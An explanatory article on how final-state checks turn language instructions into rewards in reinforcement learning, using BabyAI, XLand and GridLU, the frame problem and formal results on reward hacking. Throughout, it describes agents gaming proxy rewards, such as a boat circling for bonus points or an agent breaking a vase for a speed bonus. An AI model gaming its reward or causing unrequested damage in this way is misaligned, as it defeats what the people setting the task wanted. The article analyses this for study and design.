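# Final-state reward checks and the intended task in language-specified reinforcement learning

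## An instruction, a learning agent and a check of the final state

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error from a numerical reward that measures how well it did. In the language-specified form, the agent also receives an instruction such as "pick up a red object", and the reward depends on whether it followed the instruction. A second program usually calculates the reward, often by checking only the final state, such as whether the agent is holding something red. This check is quick to run and lets the agent choose how to complete the task. But it captures only part of what the person who gave the instruction wanted, so an agent can receive full reward for behaviour that this person would reject.

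### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

The textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* (Sutton and Barto, 2018) gives the standard terms. The *agent* learns and makes decisions, and the *environment* is everything outside it. At each time step, the agent receives some representation of the environment's *state*, or current situation, and selects an *action*. One step later, the environment returns a new state and a *reward*, which is a single number. The agent's *policy* gives the probability of choosing each available action in every state. The agent learns by using experience to change its policy so that it receives more reward.

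Many tasks break naturally into *episodes*, separate attempts with a definite end, after which the environment resets. A *run* is one episode from start to end, with its states and actions in order. What the agent tries to maximise is the *return*, the sum of the rewards still to come, and in most work this is a discounted sum:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

Here γ, the discount rate, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth about 0.91 at the start if it arrives at step 10, and about 0.55 if it arrives at step 60.

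Discounting matters most when the agent can earn only one reward. In an exercise by Sutton and Barto, a maze robot receives +1 for escaping and 0 at all other times, with no discounting. After much training, it is no better at escaping. One problem is that an escape after ten steps earns the same +1 as an escape after ten thousand, so the reward doesn't favour the quicker route. Researchers call a reward *sparse* when, like this one, it is zero almost everywhere. Sparse rewards also make it hard to start learning, because an untrained agent must reach the goal by luck before it has any success to learn from.

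### "Pick up a red object"

In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning Informed by Natural Language*, Luketina, Nardelli and colleagues (2019) distinguish language-assisted learning, where text helps the agent with a task (a game manual explaining which key opens which door), from language-conditional learning, where the text is part of the task itself. Instruction following is language-conditional, and both the policy and the reward depend on the state and the instruction. A state in which the agent holds a red key may earn a reward of 1 under one instruction and 0 under another, so an agent that ignores the instruction cannot do well for long.

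In *Learning to Understand Goal Specifications by Modelling Reward*, Bahdanau, Hill and colleagues (2018) write Γ(c) for the set of states that satisfy an instruction c. The reward is 1 if the current state belongs to Γ(c) and 0 otherwise.

*BabyAI* (Chevalier-Boisvert, Bahdanau and colleagues, 2018) places an agent in a small two-dimensional grid with balls, boxes and keys in six colours: red, green, blue, purple, yellow and grey. The agent has seven actions: turn left, turn right, move forward, pick up, drop, toggle (which opens doors) and done. It sees a square of seven by seven tiles in the direction it faces, but cannot see through walls or closed doors. At every step it also receives the instruction, a sentence from an artificial subset of English that allows about 2.48 × 10¹⁹ instructions. That is too many to write a separate reward for each by hand, so the reward has to come from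 a general rule for reading the sentences.

Suppose a room holds a red ball, a red key, a blue box and a few other things, and the instruction is "pick up a red object", where "object" covers balls, boxes and keys. The programmer needs a true-or-false statement about the state, called the *goal condition*, to represent this instruction. The obvious choice is "the agent is carrying something red". A *final-state check* is a rule that gives a reward once, when the goal condition becomes true, and then usually ends the episode. An agent that turns, walks four tiles and picks up the red key passes this check, and so does one that first carries every blue thing in the room to a different corner.

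BabyAI's rule also reduces the reward for longer successful runs. A successful run receives 1 − 0.9n/n_max, where n is the number of steps taken and n_max is the number allowed. With a limit of 100 steps, the reward is 0.91 for success after 10 steps, 0.10 for success on the last step, and 0 for failure. The number of steps is the only feature of the route that affects the reward.

Learning from so little takes many attempts. In the BabyAI level PickupLoc, the agent works in a single room and follows "pick up" instructions that can also mention a location, such as "behind you". A hand-written demonstrator needs about six steps per task. The reinforcement learning agent that Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues trained needed 1.4 to 1.7 million episodes to reach a 99% success rate.

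### Why designers check only the final state

Much of the appeal of a programmed check is that it can grade a million and a half runs quickly. A person who spent ten seconds on each run would need more than 4,000 hours to grade one agent's training, while a program can look up what the agent is carrying in almost no time. But the check can still be hard to write. Bahdanau and colleagues point out that a programmed reward requires a full interpreter for the instruction language, and for unrestricted English that would mean solving language understanding first.

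A final-state check also leaves the method open. Sutton and Barto recommend this, writing that the reward should communicate "what you want achieved, not how you want it achieved". BabyAI instructions, for instance, leave out most of the steps. An agent sent to fetch something from behind a locked door may have to find a key and move an obstacle, and the designer need not foresee either. An agent with this freedom can find methods that no designer would have thought of. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, give the example of Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol. The move surprised human experts and proved pivotal.

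The main alternative is to reward progress along the way, which is called *reward shaping*. It speeds up learning but easily goes wrong. Sutton and Barto warn that a chess program rewarded for capturing pieces might learn to capture pieces and lose the game. Krakovna and colleagues describe a similar failure in the boat-racing game Coast Runners. The designers wanted the boat to finish the race quickly and added a reward for hitting green blocks along the track, but the agent learned to go in circles, hitting the same blocks repeatedly. In the red-object room, a small bonus for every step towards something red would have the same flaw, since an agent could collect it indefinitely by stepping back and forth. Potential-based shaping avoids this problem because it subtracts for stepping away what it added for stepping closer, so the best policy stays the same. Designers who improvise their shaping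 rewards do not reliably arrive at this form.

*The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 24 expert practitioners, 92% of whom said they had designed their most recent reward function by trial and error. In a separate study, 30 experts wrote rewards for a simple grid world with food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it is not thirsty, and its true score is the number of time steps on which it is not hungry. Even in this small problem, more than half of the experts (53%) wrote a reward whose best policy departs significantly from what they intended. They tended to treat the reward as a grade for each separate move, whereas the learning algorithm adds the rewards up. The task runs over 200 steps and has no single final state to check, so the result is stronger evidence against hand-made rewards than for final-state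 checks.

Sparse rewards, however, are hard to learn from, which is why, according to Booth and colleagues, practitioners rarely use them. For example, in *Grounded Language Learning in a Simulated 3D World*, Hermann, Hill and colleagues (2017) placed an agent in a room with two objects and gave it a one-word instruction that picked out one of them. The agent received +1 for selecting the right object and −1 for the wrong one, and either choice ended the episode. With reinforcement learning alone, the agent had learned nothing after millions of episodes.

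They kept the reward unchanged and gave the agent extra prediction tasks, such as predicting what it would see next and which words the instruction contained. The agent then learned. *ECHO* (2026) applies much the same idea to language models that work at a computer's command line. The model also learns to predict the terminal's output, so it learns something even from a failed run. This weakens the argument that slow learning calls for hand-made intermediate rewards, because designers can speed up learning by changing how the agent is trained, without changing the check. However, extra prediction tasks don't affect whether the check matches the intended task.

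### From SHRDLU to language-model agents

Between 1968 and 1970, Terry Winograd wrote SHRDLU at MIT, a program that moved simulated blocks in response to typed English commands. Winograd had to code its grammar and basic vocabulary by hand, though a user could add a word such as "steeple" by defining it in terms the program already had. Later systems translated instructions into a formal language, often with some machine learning in the translation step. By 2017 and 2018, neural networks were learning from reward how to connect words with sights and actions, in the 3D rooms of Hermann and colleagues, in BabyAI, and in a grid world that Bahdanau and colleagues called GridLU in honour of SHRDLU. The hand-coding had moved from the agent to the reward program, which still needed a definition of every word. Today's language-model agents already have a broad command of English when this training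 starts, but researchers often still use a program to compute their reward. A terminal agent edits files and runs commands, and a verifier then checks whether it succeeded. For web agents, Chae, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites*, had a coding model build working copies of 149 websites and then generated 7,400 tasks for them, each with a sentence and a program that checks the final state and returns a yes-or-no reward.

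### Four things that can come apart

The word "goal" can refer to any of four things in such a system, and much confusion comes from running them together. In the red-object room they are:

- What the person meant. The *intended task* is the set of ways of acting that the person would accept as having done it. Here that might be lifting one red thing and leaving the rest of the room as it was.
- What the sentence says: pick up a red object. The rest of the room does not come into it.
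- What the program checks: the agent is carrying something, and it is red.
- What the agent learns to pursue. This is shorthand for the outcome that its policy reliably brings about, including in rooms it never met in training.

The *wording gap* is the difference between what the person meant and the literal meaning of the sentence. People leave out what they expect a listener to fill in. Someone who asks for a red object may mean the ball, and probably won't think to add that the blue things should stay where they are. A program that captured the literal sentence perfectly would still miss both details.

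The *coding gap* is the difference between what the sentence means and what the program checks. "Pick up" describes an act, but the program checks a condition, "is carrying". If an episode began with the red key already in the agent's hand, the goal condition would be true although the agent had picked nothing up. *UI-Mate* (2026), a project that trains agents to operate graphical interfaces, guards against this error by requiring every check to return 0 on the starting state and 1 on a reference state in which the task is complete. Because this requirement covers only two states, a separate stage examines whether the check captures the instruction or merely agrees with the reference.

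Sometimes the instruction does not specify exactly what the program should test. For GridLU, Bahdanau and colleagues had to decide whether a block in the top right corner is "above" a block in the bottom left. They counted a block as above another only if it was immediately above it, a choice they describe as arbitrary.

Simple mistakes are common even with current tools. Human raters examined a small sample of about 30 web tasks that Chae and colleagues generated, and judged the automatic check correct in 76% of them. The most frequent cause of error was that resetting a site's database did not always restore the same data. Re-running the validation programs can catch that kind of error, but not a program that reliably tests the wrong thing.

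The *learning gap* is the difference between what the program checks and what the agent learns to pursue. Suppose that in every training room the only red object is also the only ball. A policy of fetching red things and a policy of fetching balls then earn identical rewards, so the rewards do not distinguish between them. The policies behave differently only when the agent enters a room with, for example, a red key and a blue ball. The check may be flawless in this case, and repairing it would not help, because the problem is that the red object was a ball in every training room.

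## How an instruction is turned into a check

The coding gap arises before training, when a programmer turns an instruction into something a program can test. In BabyAI, the program starts from a short structured record, such as "action: pick up, colour: red", and generates both the agent's sentence and the check from it, so it never has to interpret English. The programmer still has to decide what each word means in the grid, which takes more decisions than are apparent from the sentence.

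### Finding the objects

Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues' grammar has four kinds of command: go to an object, pick one up, open a door, and put one object next to another. A description can include a colour and a location, as in "the red key on your left", and the words "and", "then" and "after you" join commands into longer instructions. Some levels use looser descriptions. Farama Foundation's *Pickup Dist* documents a level whose instruction gives the object's type, its colour or both. For example, "pick up a red object" gives only the colour.

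The *verifier* is the part of the program that judges success. BabyAI's original code repository is *BabyAI 1.1*, from Mila, the Montreal institute that created the platform. Facebook's *modeling_long_term_future*, a research project that built on BabyAI's code, also contains an early version of the verifier. In this version, a description has four fields: type, colour, state (such as locked) and location. An empty field matches anything. At the start of the episode, the verifier searches the grid cell by cell and keeps every object that matches the description.

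In a room with a red ball, a red key and a blue box, "a red object" matches both the ball and the key, and lifting either one passes the check. The description has no field for the article, so "the red object" would match the same two, although a person who says "the" usually has one object in mind. Because the type field is empty, the description also matches doors. This doesn't matter here, because the agent cannot lift a door, but going to a red door would satisfy "go to a red object".

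The verifier checks locations even more loosely. It counts an object as "on your left" if it is anywhere to the left of the agent's line of sight, so a key five tiles ahead and one tile to the left counts as both "on your left" and "in front of you". The early code also interprets locations in command sequences in a way that speakers are very unlikely to intend. In "go to the blue door, then pick up the key on your left", it determines "left" using the agent's position at the start of the episode and the direction the agent faces on reaching the door.

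### Paying for the pick-up

In simplified form, the early check for "pick up", together with BabyAI's payout, works like this:

```
at the start of the episode:
    targets = all objects on the grid that match the description
    held_before = nothing

after every action:
    held_now = whatever the agent is carrying
    if held_before is nothing and held_now is in targets:
        pay 1 - 0.9 * steps / max_steps
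        end the episode
    held_before = held_now
```

Comparing two moments lets the verifier test whether the agent lifted an object as well as whether it is carrying one. The comparison does not cover an agent that starts the episode holding a red key, because the verifier has no earlier state on the first step and treats the hand as previously empty. The scan of the grid happens to cover this case, since a key in the agent's hand is not on the grid and so never enters the set of targets. But the agent also receives nothing if it puts that key down and picks it up again, even though it has then picked up a red object.

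The check for "open", by contrast, passes when the agent faces a matching open door. It does not compare the door's state with the previous step, so it would pass as soon as the agent faced a matching door that had been open from the start.

Suppose the limit is 64 steps. An agent that turns once, walks four tiles and lifts the red key has used 6 steps and receives a reward of 1 − 0.9 × 6/64, or about 0.92. If it first takes 34 steps to carry the blue box to another corner, it receives 1 − 0.9 × 40/64, or about 0.44, the same as if it had wandered about for those 34 steps. The size of the penalty also depends on the step limit, which is unrelated to the instruction. With a limit of 640 steps, the same detour would reduce the reward by only about 0.05.

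For a sequence of commands, the agent receives this reward only after completing all of them. The early verifier checks the commands in order, builds a new set of targets for each one, and does not recheck a command that has passed. An agent told to "pick up the red key, then go to the blue door" can therefore drop the key on the way and still receive the reward, though whoever gave the instruction probably wanted the key at the door.

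### Particular objects or current colours

The early verifier chooses its targets once and doesn't look at their colour again. Such a check is *object-bound*, because it pays for lifting one of certain individual objects. A programmer could instead write a *property-reading* check, which looks at whatever the agent is carrying and tests whether it is red at that moment. In BabyAI the choice makes no difference to "pick up a red object", since nothing there changes colour. It would matter if the agent had a paintbrush:

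| What the agent does | Object-bound check | Property-reading check |
|---|---|---|
| Lifts the red key | Pays | Pays |
| Paints the blue box red, then lifts it | Does not pay | Pays |
| Paints the red key blue, then lifts it | Pays | Does not pay |
| Lifts the blue box, then paints it red in its hand | Does not pay | Pays, unless the check also requires an empty hand one step earlier |

Which check is better depends on what the person wanted. Someone who needs something red for a display may be happy with the painted box, but someone who wants one of the objects that were originally red would reject it, and might accept the key even after it had turned blue.

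An object-bound check works better when an instruction identifies an object by its location. For example, BabyAI's early verifier passes "go to the ball behind you" when the agent stands next to the ball and faces it. If the program recalculated "behind you" after every action, the agent could never succeed, because a ball it faces is in front of it. An object-bound check avoids this by fixing the set of matching balls at the start.

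A property-reading check works better than an object-bound one when objects can appear during the episode. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) introduced XLand, a simulated 3D world with program-generated landscapes and goals. An XLand goal is a condition on the current state, such as hold(me, yellow sphere). *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team, 2023) extended XLand. In one of its tasks, the player must hold a black cube that does not exist at the start. The player has to find the situation that creates the cube and avoid another that destroys the ingredients. An object-bound check would search the starting scene, find no black cube, and never give a reward.

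### When the episode ends

Two programs with the same goal condition can set different tasks if they end the episode differently. In PickupDist, the episode ends when the agent picks up a matching object or runs out of time, but not when it picks up the wrong object. The early verifier returns true or false after each action, and false means only that the agent hasn't succeeded yet. An agent that can put objects down can therefore try one after another until it receives the reward.

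Farama Foundation's *Fetch* documents a stricter task in MiniGrid, the grid-world library that now includes BabyAI. The agent receives a sentence such as "go fetch a red key" in a room with two or three objects, and lifting the wrong one ends the episode with zero reward. Because the agent gets only one choice, it has a strong reason to attend to the sentence. However, the same rule would make many BabyAI tasks impossible. If the red ball is behind a locked door, the agent must first pick up a key, which would end the episode. The programmer would then have to list everything the agent may lift along the way, which a final-state check was supposed to make unnecessary.

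A third possibility is to make the agent declare that it has finished. In the task that Farama Foundation's *Go To Object* describes, the agent earns a reward only if it performs the "done" action next to the right object. BabyAI's early check for "go to" has no such requirement, so an agent passes even if it only faces the object on its way to somewhere else. Requiring a declaration rules out these accidental successes, provided that the task penalizes wrong declarations. An agent that could perform "done" at every step without penalty would soon succeed by accident as often as before.

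In GridLU, Bahdanau and colleagues ran 30-step episodes and counted an episode as a success if its final state satisfied the instruction. An agent that put the right block in place and then moved it away before the end would have failed.

XLand also continues each episode after success, for a fixed 900 steps. Instead of checking only the final state, it gives the player a reward of 1 for each step on which its goal holds. If the goal is "hold a red object", a player that lifts one on step 100 and holds it until the end receives an undiscounted total of about 800, while a player that drops it a step later receives about 1. The task is therefore to get hold of a red object quickly and keep holding it, which is more than "pick up" requires.

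Rewarding the agent at every step suits instructions to avoid something. In XLand's version of hide and seek, the hider's goal is not(see(opponent, me)). A check that gave one reward and then ended the episode would give the hider its full reward as soon as the seeker was looking elsewhere.

### Decisions that the sentence leaves open

Ordinary words are rarely precise enough for a program to check. In GridLU, for example, "above" requires one block to be immediately above the other. Suppose the grid is five tiles by five, a blue square lies in the middle of the bottom row, and the instruction is to put a red circle above it. Only one tile is immediately above the square, but four are above it in the same column, and 20 are in some higher row. The strict rule makes success rarer, and so harder to reach by luck, but it also rejects many arrangements that a person might accept.

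Bahdanau and colleagues also used this rule to measure success. Their best agent trained on the programmed reward succeeded in 99.9% of episodes, which shows how well it learned the rule. An agent with a looser but still natural interpretation of "above" would have scored worse. Even AGILE, their method for learning the check from examples, had to learn this sense of the word.

XLand's goals make the decisions easier to see, because the designers built them from a small stock of yes-or-no conditions. In the original version these are being near something, being on it, seeing it and holding it, along with their negations. A goal can have several options, and each option is a list of conditions that must all hold at once. Stooke and colleagues write the reward in state s as

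r(s) = maxᵢ minⱼ φᵢⱼ(s)

where φᵢⱼ(s) is 1 if condition j of option i is true and 0 if it is false. The minimum works as "and", since one false condition brings it down to 0, and the maximum works as "or". Suppose that the goal is to hold the red ball while not near the blue box, or to hold the red key while not near the blue box. A player that stands far from the box with the key in its hand scores min(0, 1) = 0 on the first option and min(1, 1) = 1 on the second, so its reward is 1.

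The formula is exact, but the designers still had to choose a definition for each condition. In the later version of XLand, two things are "near" each other if they are at most one metre apart, so a player that has to be near its target gets no reward at 1.1 metres. Two things are "touching" if they are within a millimetre of each other. A player can "see" an object in the usual sense, while one object "sees" another if nothing blocks the straight line between their centres.

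Negation creates a less obvious problem. The condition not(hold(me, black cube)) is true after a player puts down the black cube, but it is also true if the player never picked up the cube or if the world contains no black cube. "Put down" presupposes that the listener is holding the object. BabyAI's early check for "drop" includes this requirement: the agent must have been carrying the object one step earlier and be carrying nothing now.

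### Turning failed runs into training data

Once a programmer has written a check, a program can use it to score a run against instructions that the agent never received. This helps with sparse rewards, because a run that fails one instruction has often satisfied another. For example, if the agent is told to "pick up a red object" and lifts a blue box, its reward is 0. In *hindsight instruction relabelling*, a program can then store a second copy of the run with the instruction "pick up a blue object" and a reward of 1.

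The altered copy is still an accurate record of how the world works, because the same actions would have moved the box in the same way whatever instruction the agent had received. Only the instruction and the reward need to change. The learning algorithm must be *off-policy*, meaning that it can learn from actions its current policy would not have chosen.

Jiang, Gu and colleagues (2019), in *Language as an Abstraction for Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used relabelling to train an agent that pushes coloured objects around in a physics simulation. They adapted it from hindsight experience replay, an earlier method that replaces the intended goal state with a state the agent did reach. For a robot told to move to a certain point, designers can also give partial credit for getting closer. But there is no obvious way to measure how close a scene is to satisfying a sentence such as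 "there is a red ball behind the blue cube". Relabelling gives the agent some successes to learn from without such a measure.

Jiang and colleagues' method needs a check that takes a state and an instruction and returns true or false, and a source of sentences that are true of a given state. Either can be a program, a person or a trained model. Most sentences that are true of a scene after an action were also true before it. If the agent nudges a cube, for example, the green sphere is still to the left of the yellow one, and the agent deserves no credit for that. One of their reward rules therefore gives a reward only when the instruction was false before the action and is true after it. This generalizes BabyAI's test that the agent was carrying nothing a step earlier.

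Röder, Eppe and Wermter (2022), in *Grounding Hindsight Instructions in Multi-Goal Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, tested hindsight instructions on a simulated robot arm with two objects in front of it. If the robot is told to "reach the green cube" but touches the blue one, a hand-written program relabels the run "reach the blue cube". In a second version, a neural network writes the new instruction. It learns from successful runs to predict the robot's instruction from the sequence of states. They found that these self-generated instructions improved the agent's learning performance by a third, and that the gain grew with task complexity.

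Relabelling also gives the check more influence over what the agent learns. The network in the second version is trained on runs that passed the check, so if the check misdefines a word, the network will learn the same mistake and repeat it when relabelling failed runs. Röder and colleagues defined "reach" as touching the right object lightly without moving either object too far. If they had tested only for contact, a run in which the arm swept both cubes off the table could have entered the training data as an example of "reach the blue cube".

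## What a check of the final state cannot tell apart

Even a carefully written check classifies states, whereas the person who gave the instruction would accept or reject whole runs. The *goal set*, G, is the set of states in which the goal condition is true. The check rewards a run if it reaches a state in G within the step limit. The intended task, I, is the set of all runs that the person would accept.

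Let P be the set of runs that the check pays. P and I can differ in two ways:

- A *false pass* is a run in P but not in I. For example, the agent breaks a vase on its way to the red key and still receives the reward.
- A *false fail* is a run in I but not in P. For example, the agent starts an episode with the red key in its hand, puts it down and picks it up again, and BabyAI's early verifier pays nothing.

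A change that reduces false passes can increase false fails. If the programmer changes the goal condition to "the agent is carrying something red and nothing else has moved", the check rejects some destructive runs, but it also rejects an agent that had to push a box aside to reach the key. False fails are common in practice too. *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (Abrich, 2026) cites an audit of five benchmarks for agents that operate computers, in which 15.3% of 150 sampled fail verdicts were wrong.

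A better choice of G can remove some of these errors, but not all. Suppose someone is asleep in a side room, and the agent can reach the red key either through that room or along a corridor of the same length. Both runs end on the same tile, with the agent facing the same way and holding the same key, but the person who set the task accepts only the run along the corridor. Since the final states are identical, a check based on any G accepts both runs or rejects both, and so gets one wrong. A final-state check can match the intended task exactly only if the person who set it would give the same verdict on all runs that end in the same state.

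BabyAI's reward has the same limit, because it depends on the route only through the number of steps. Two 20-step runs that end in different states earn the same reward if both states are in G.

### What gets lost

The missing information is of four main kinds:

| Requirement | A run that violates it and still gets paid | Where the evidence is |
|---|---|---|
| Frame condition: everything else stays as it was | The agent breaks a vase and lifts the red key | In the final state, but the goal condition ignores it |
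| Path constraint: the agent must, or must not, go about it in a certain way | The agent walks through the room where someone is asleep | Only in earlier states |
| Order: one thing must happen before another | Told to open the blue door and then lift the key, the agent lifts the key first, and the check tests only that the door is open and the key is in its hand | Only in earlier states |
| Persistence: the result must last | The agent lifts the key and would have dropped it one step later | After the episode has ended |

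BabyAI's verifier checks commands joined by "then" or "after you" in sequence, so for these instructions it checks more than the final state.

Frame conditions are harder to write down because they cover so much. Abrich contrasts them with the *postcondition*, the change the person asked for. In the red-object room, the postcondition is that the agent holds something red, and the frame condition covers the vase, the blue box, the doors and everything else. The verifiers Abrich audited tested postconditions well but missed some unrequested changes. Testing a frame condition also takes more than one state, because a vase that is broken at the end may have been broken at the start.

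The term comes from a problem in logic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* explains that McCarthy and Hayes asked in 1969 how to describe the effects of an action without also listing everything the action leaves unchanged. Suppose a program's only rules are that painting an object gives it a new colour and moving an object gives it a new position. Someone paints a red object blue in the house and then moves it to the garden. The rules imply that the object is now in the garden, but not that it is blue, because they don't exclude the possibility that moving it changed its colour.

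The programmer can fill this gap with *frame axioms*, which are rules about what an action does not change. *Reasoning about Noisy Sensors and Effectors in the Situation Calculus* contains one that would suit a room with a vase: after a robot drops something, an unbroken object stays unbroken if it is not the thing dropped or if it is not fragile. But a full description of M actions and N properties needs almost M × N such rules. For BabyAI's seven actions and a room with 30 properties, that could mean about 200 rules.

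Logicians got around this by assuming that an action leaves a property unchanged unless there is evidence that it doesn't, a default called the *common sense law of inertia*. Making the default work in formal logic was difficult, but the Encyclopedia now describes the technical problem as more or less solved.

The designer of a check needs a rule about what *may* change. The law of inertia concerns what does change, which a simulator already calculates, so the broken vase is already in its memory. Forbidding every change the instruction doesn't mention would be too strict, since the agent has to walk, open doors and sometimes move things out of the way.

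It is also unclear what "nothing else" would include. A single step to the left changes the agent's distance from every object in the room. The Encyclopedia gives an example from the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who defined a particle as a "fridgeon" whenever his fridge is switched on. Switching off the fridge then changes every particle in the universe. A check should ignore properties like this one, so someone has to decide which properties it counts.

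### A vase on the short route

Suppose a vase stands between the agent and the red key. The direct route takes 8 steps, including the pick-up, and breaks the vase. A route around it takes 12 steps. With a limit of 64 steps, BabyAI's formula gives:

- direct route, vase broken: 1 − 0.9 × 8/64 = 0.8875
- detour, vase intact: 1 − 0.9 × 12/64 = 0.83125

The direct route therefore receives 0.05625 more reward. The goal condition does not distinguish between the two runs, so the speed bonus gives the damaging run the higher reward. In the software tasks that Abrich audited, by contrast, a run with a duplicate payment request received exactly the same reward as a correct run. Abrich concludes that training on such a reward would neither correct the duplicate nor encourage it.

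Without discounting, a penalty for breaking the vase must exceed 0.05625 to reverse the agent's choice. Each extra step of detour raises this threshold by 0.9/64, or about 0.014, so a penalty that protects the vase in one room may be too small in a room with a longer detour.

Discounting also raises the threshold. Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues trained their agents with a discount rate of 0.99. At the start of the episode, the direct route is worth 0.99⁷ × 0.8875, or about 0.827, and the detour is worth 0.99¹¹ × 0.83125, or about 0.744. A penalty applied with the final reward would therefore have to exceed about 0.089. A designer who compared only the undiscounted rewards and chose a penalty of 0.06 would still get an agent that breaks the vase. Removing the speed bonus would not be enough either, because discounting alone makes the shorter route worth more.

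### When one reward is a safe substitute for another

The payout in this example is a stand-in, or *proxy*, for what the person cares about. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give an exact definition of when a proxy can mislead. Let J(π) be the expected return of a policy π, which is its average return over many runs. A proxy and a true reward are *hackable*, relative to an environment and a set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

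J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

Switching from π to π′ raises the proxy reward but lowers the true reward.

Suppose the person's true reward is the BabyAI payout minus 0.5 for a broken vase. Without discounting, the detour is worth 0.83125 under both the proxy and the true reward. The direct route is worth 0.8875 under the proxy but 0.3875 under the true reward. This pair of rewards is hackable because switching from the detour to the direct route raises the proxy reward and lowers the true one.

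A proxy can leave things out and still be unhackable. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. If the proxy gives 1 each for the attic and the bedroom and ignores the kitchen, no choice that scores higher on the proxy is worse for the owner. If it rewards only the attic, cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, though the owner would prefer to have those two cleaned. In this example, leaving rooms out is harmless as long as together they are worth no more than any single room the proxy rewards.

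This is a problem for a check that also rewards speed. In the example above, one step changes the reward by only 0.014, and almost anything the check leaves out, such as the vase or the sleeper, matters more than that.

A pass-or-fail reward gives every successful run the same score, but it can still favor a destructive policy when success depends partly on chance. Suppose one policy always breaks the vase and gets the key in 99% of episodes, while another never breaks it and gets the key in 95%. A check that gives 1 for success, regardless of speed, ranks the destructive policy higher, at 0.99 against 0.95. If the true reward also subtracts 0.5 for breaking the vase, the policies' true values are 0.49 and 0.95.

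The main theorem of Skalse and colleagues generalizes this. If the agent can choose any probabilities for its actions, a proxy is unhackable in only two cases. Either it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or one of the two rewards is *trivial*, meaning it gives every policy the same value.

The proof treats each policy as a point in space. Its coordinates are the policy's *visit counts*, the expected discounted number of times it takes each action in each state. The expected return is a sum of these counts weighted by the rewards, so each reward function has one direction in which return rises fastest. If these directions differ for two reward functions, some small move raises one return and lowers the other. Such a move is possible within the set of all policies. It is also possible within the set of policies whose proxy return is within a small margin of the best possible,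 so considering only well-trained agents does not avoid the problem.

With a finite set of policies, it may be impossible to change a policy slightly and stay within the set. A second theorem states that in the finite case, every true reward has some unhackable proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this theorem by adding the condition that the policies' visit counts do not all lie on one line. The theorem guarantees only that some such proxy exists, so it doesn't show that a particular check is unhackable. In the vase example, two deterministic policies are enough to make the pair hackable.

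The main theorem proves that a bad pair of policies exists, but not that training will lead from the better policy to the worse one, or that the loss will be large. The definition of hackability is also symmetric, so it counts policies with a low proxy return and a very high true return. Skalse and colleagues remark that an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to come across a solution to climate change, yet the existence of such a policy would be enough to make a dish-washing reward hackable. They call their definition "arguably too strict" and stress that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking. Even so, the designer of a final-state check cannot assume that it is safe to optimize merely because it captures part of what the person wants.

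*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates a less demanding definition by Laidlaw and colleagues. Given a reference policy under which the proxy and the true reward are correlated, the proxy is hackable only if the policy that maximizes it has a lower true return than the reference policy. Assuming that the correlation holds, whether the direct route that breaks the vase counts as hacking depends on the reference policy. Its true return of 0.3875 is hacking compared with the 0.83125 of a careful agent that takes the detour, but an improvement on the −0.0625 of a clumsy agent that wanders for 40 steps and also breaks the vase.

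### Tasks that no reward on the current state can express

All of this assumes that there is a true reward to compare with the proxy, but a task may have no true reward that is *Markov*, meaning that it depends only on the current state, the action and possibly the next state. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) prove that no Markov reward can express some tasks, whether a task is defined as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies or a ranking of runs. One of their examples is "always move in the same direction" in a grid where the state is just the agent's position.

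A small case shows why. An agent passes two junctions, one after the other, and should turn left at one and right at the other, in either order. Let the rewards for left and right be a and b at the first junction, and c and d at the second. The four possible policies then earn:

- left, right: a + d (acceptable)
- right, left: b + c (acceptable)
- left, left: a + c (not acceptable)
- right, right: b + d (not acceptable)

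The two acceptable totals add up to a + b + c + d, and so do the two unacceptable ones. The designer therefore cannot choose numbers that make both unacceptable policies earn less than both acceptable ones. For that, the reward at the second junction would have to depend on what the agent did at the first.

Another counterexample is less worrying. In it, two policies differ only in a state that the agent never reaches. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) notes that no reward can then make one better than the other. But the two policies produce the same runs, so someone who judges runs has no reason to prefer either.

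Abel and colleagues also tested how common the problem is. They drew random sets of acceptable policies for small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, there were some sets that no reward could express. The proportion that a reward could express fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. Random sets don't represent what people ask for, so these results don't show how often the problem occurs with real instructions, but they make it unlikely that the failures are confined to a few contrived examples.

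Part of the limit comes from using a single number as the reward. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that a Markov reward with several numbers can pick out any given set of deterministic policies. At the junctions, one number could count left turns and another could count right turns, and only the acceptable policies would score at least 1 on both. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that single-number rewards also cannot express most tasks that involve several objectives, an attitude to risk, or what the agent would be *able* to do.

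A final-state check is much more limited than a Markov reward, although neither can capture the junction task. A Markov reward can include a penalty at the step when the vase breaks or whenever the agent is in the sleeper's room. The final-state check misses both problems because it gives reward only at the end and only for the red object.

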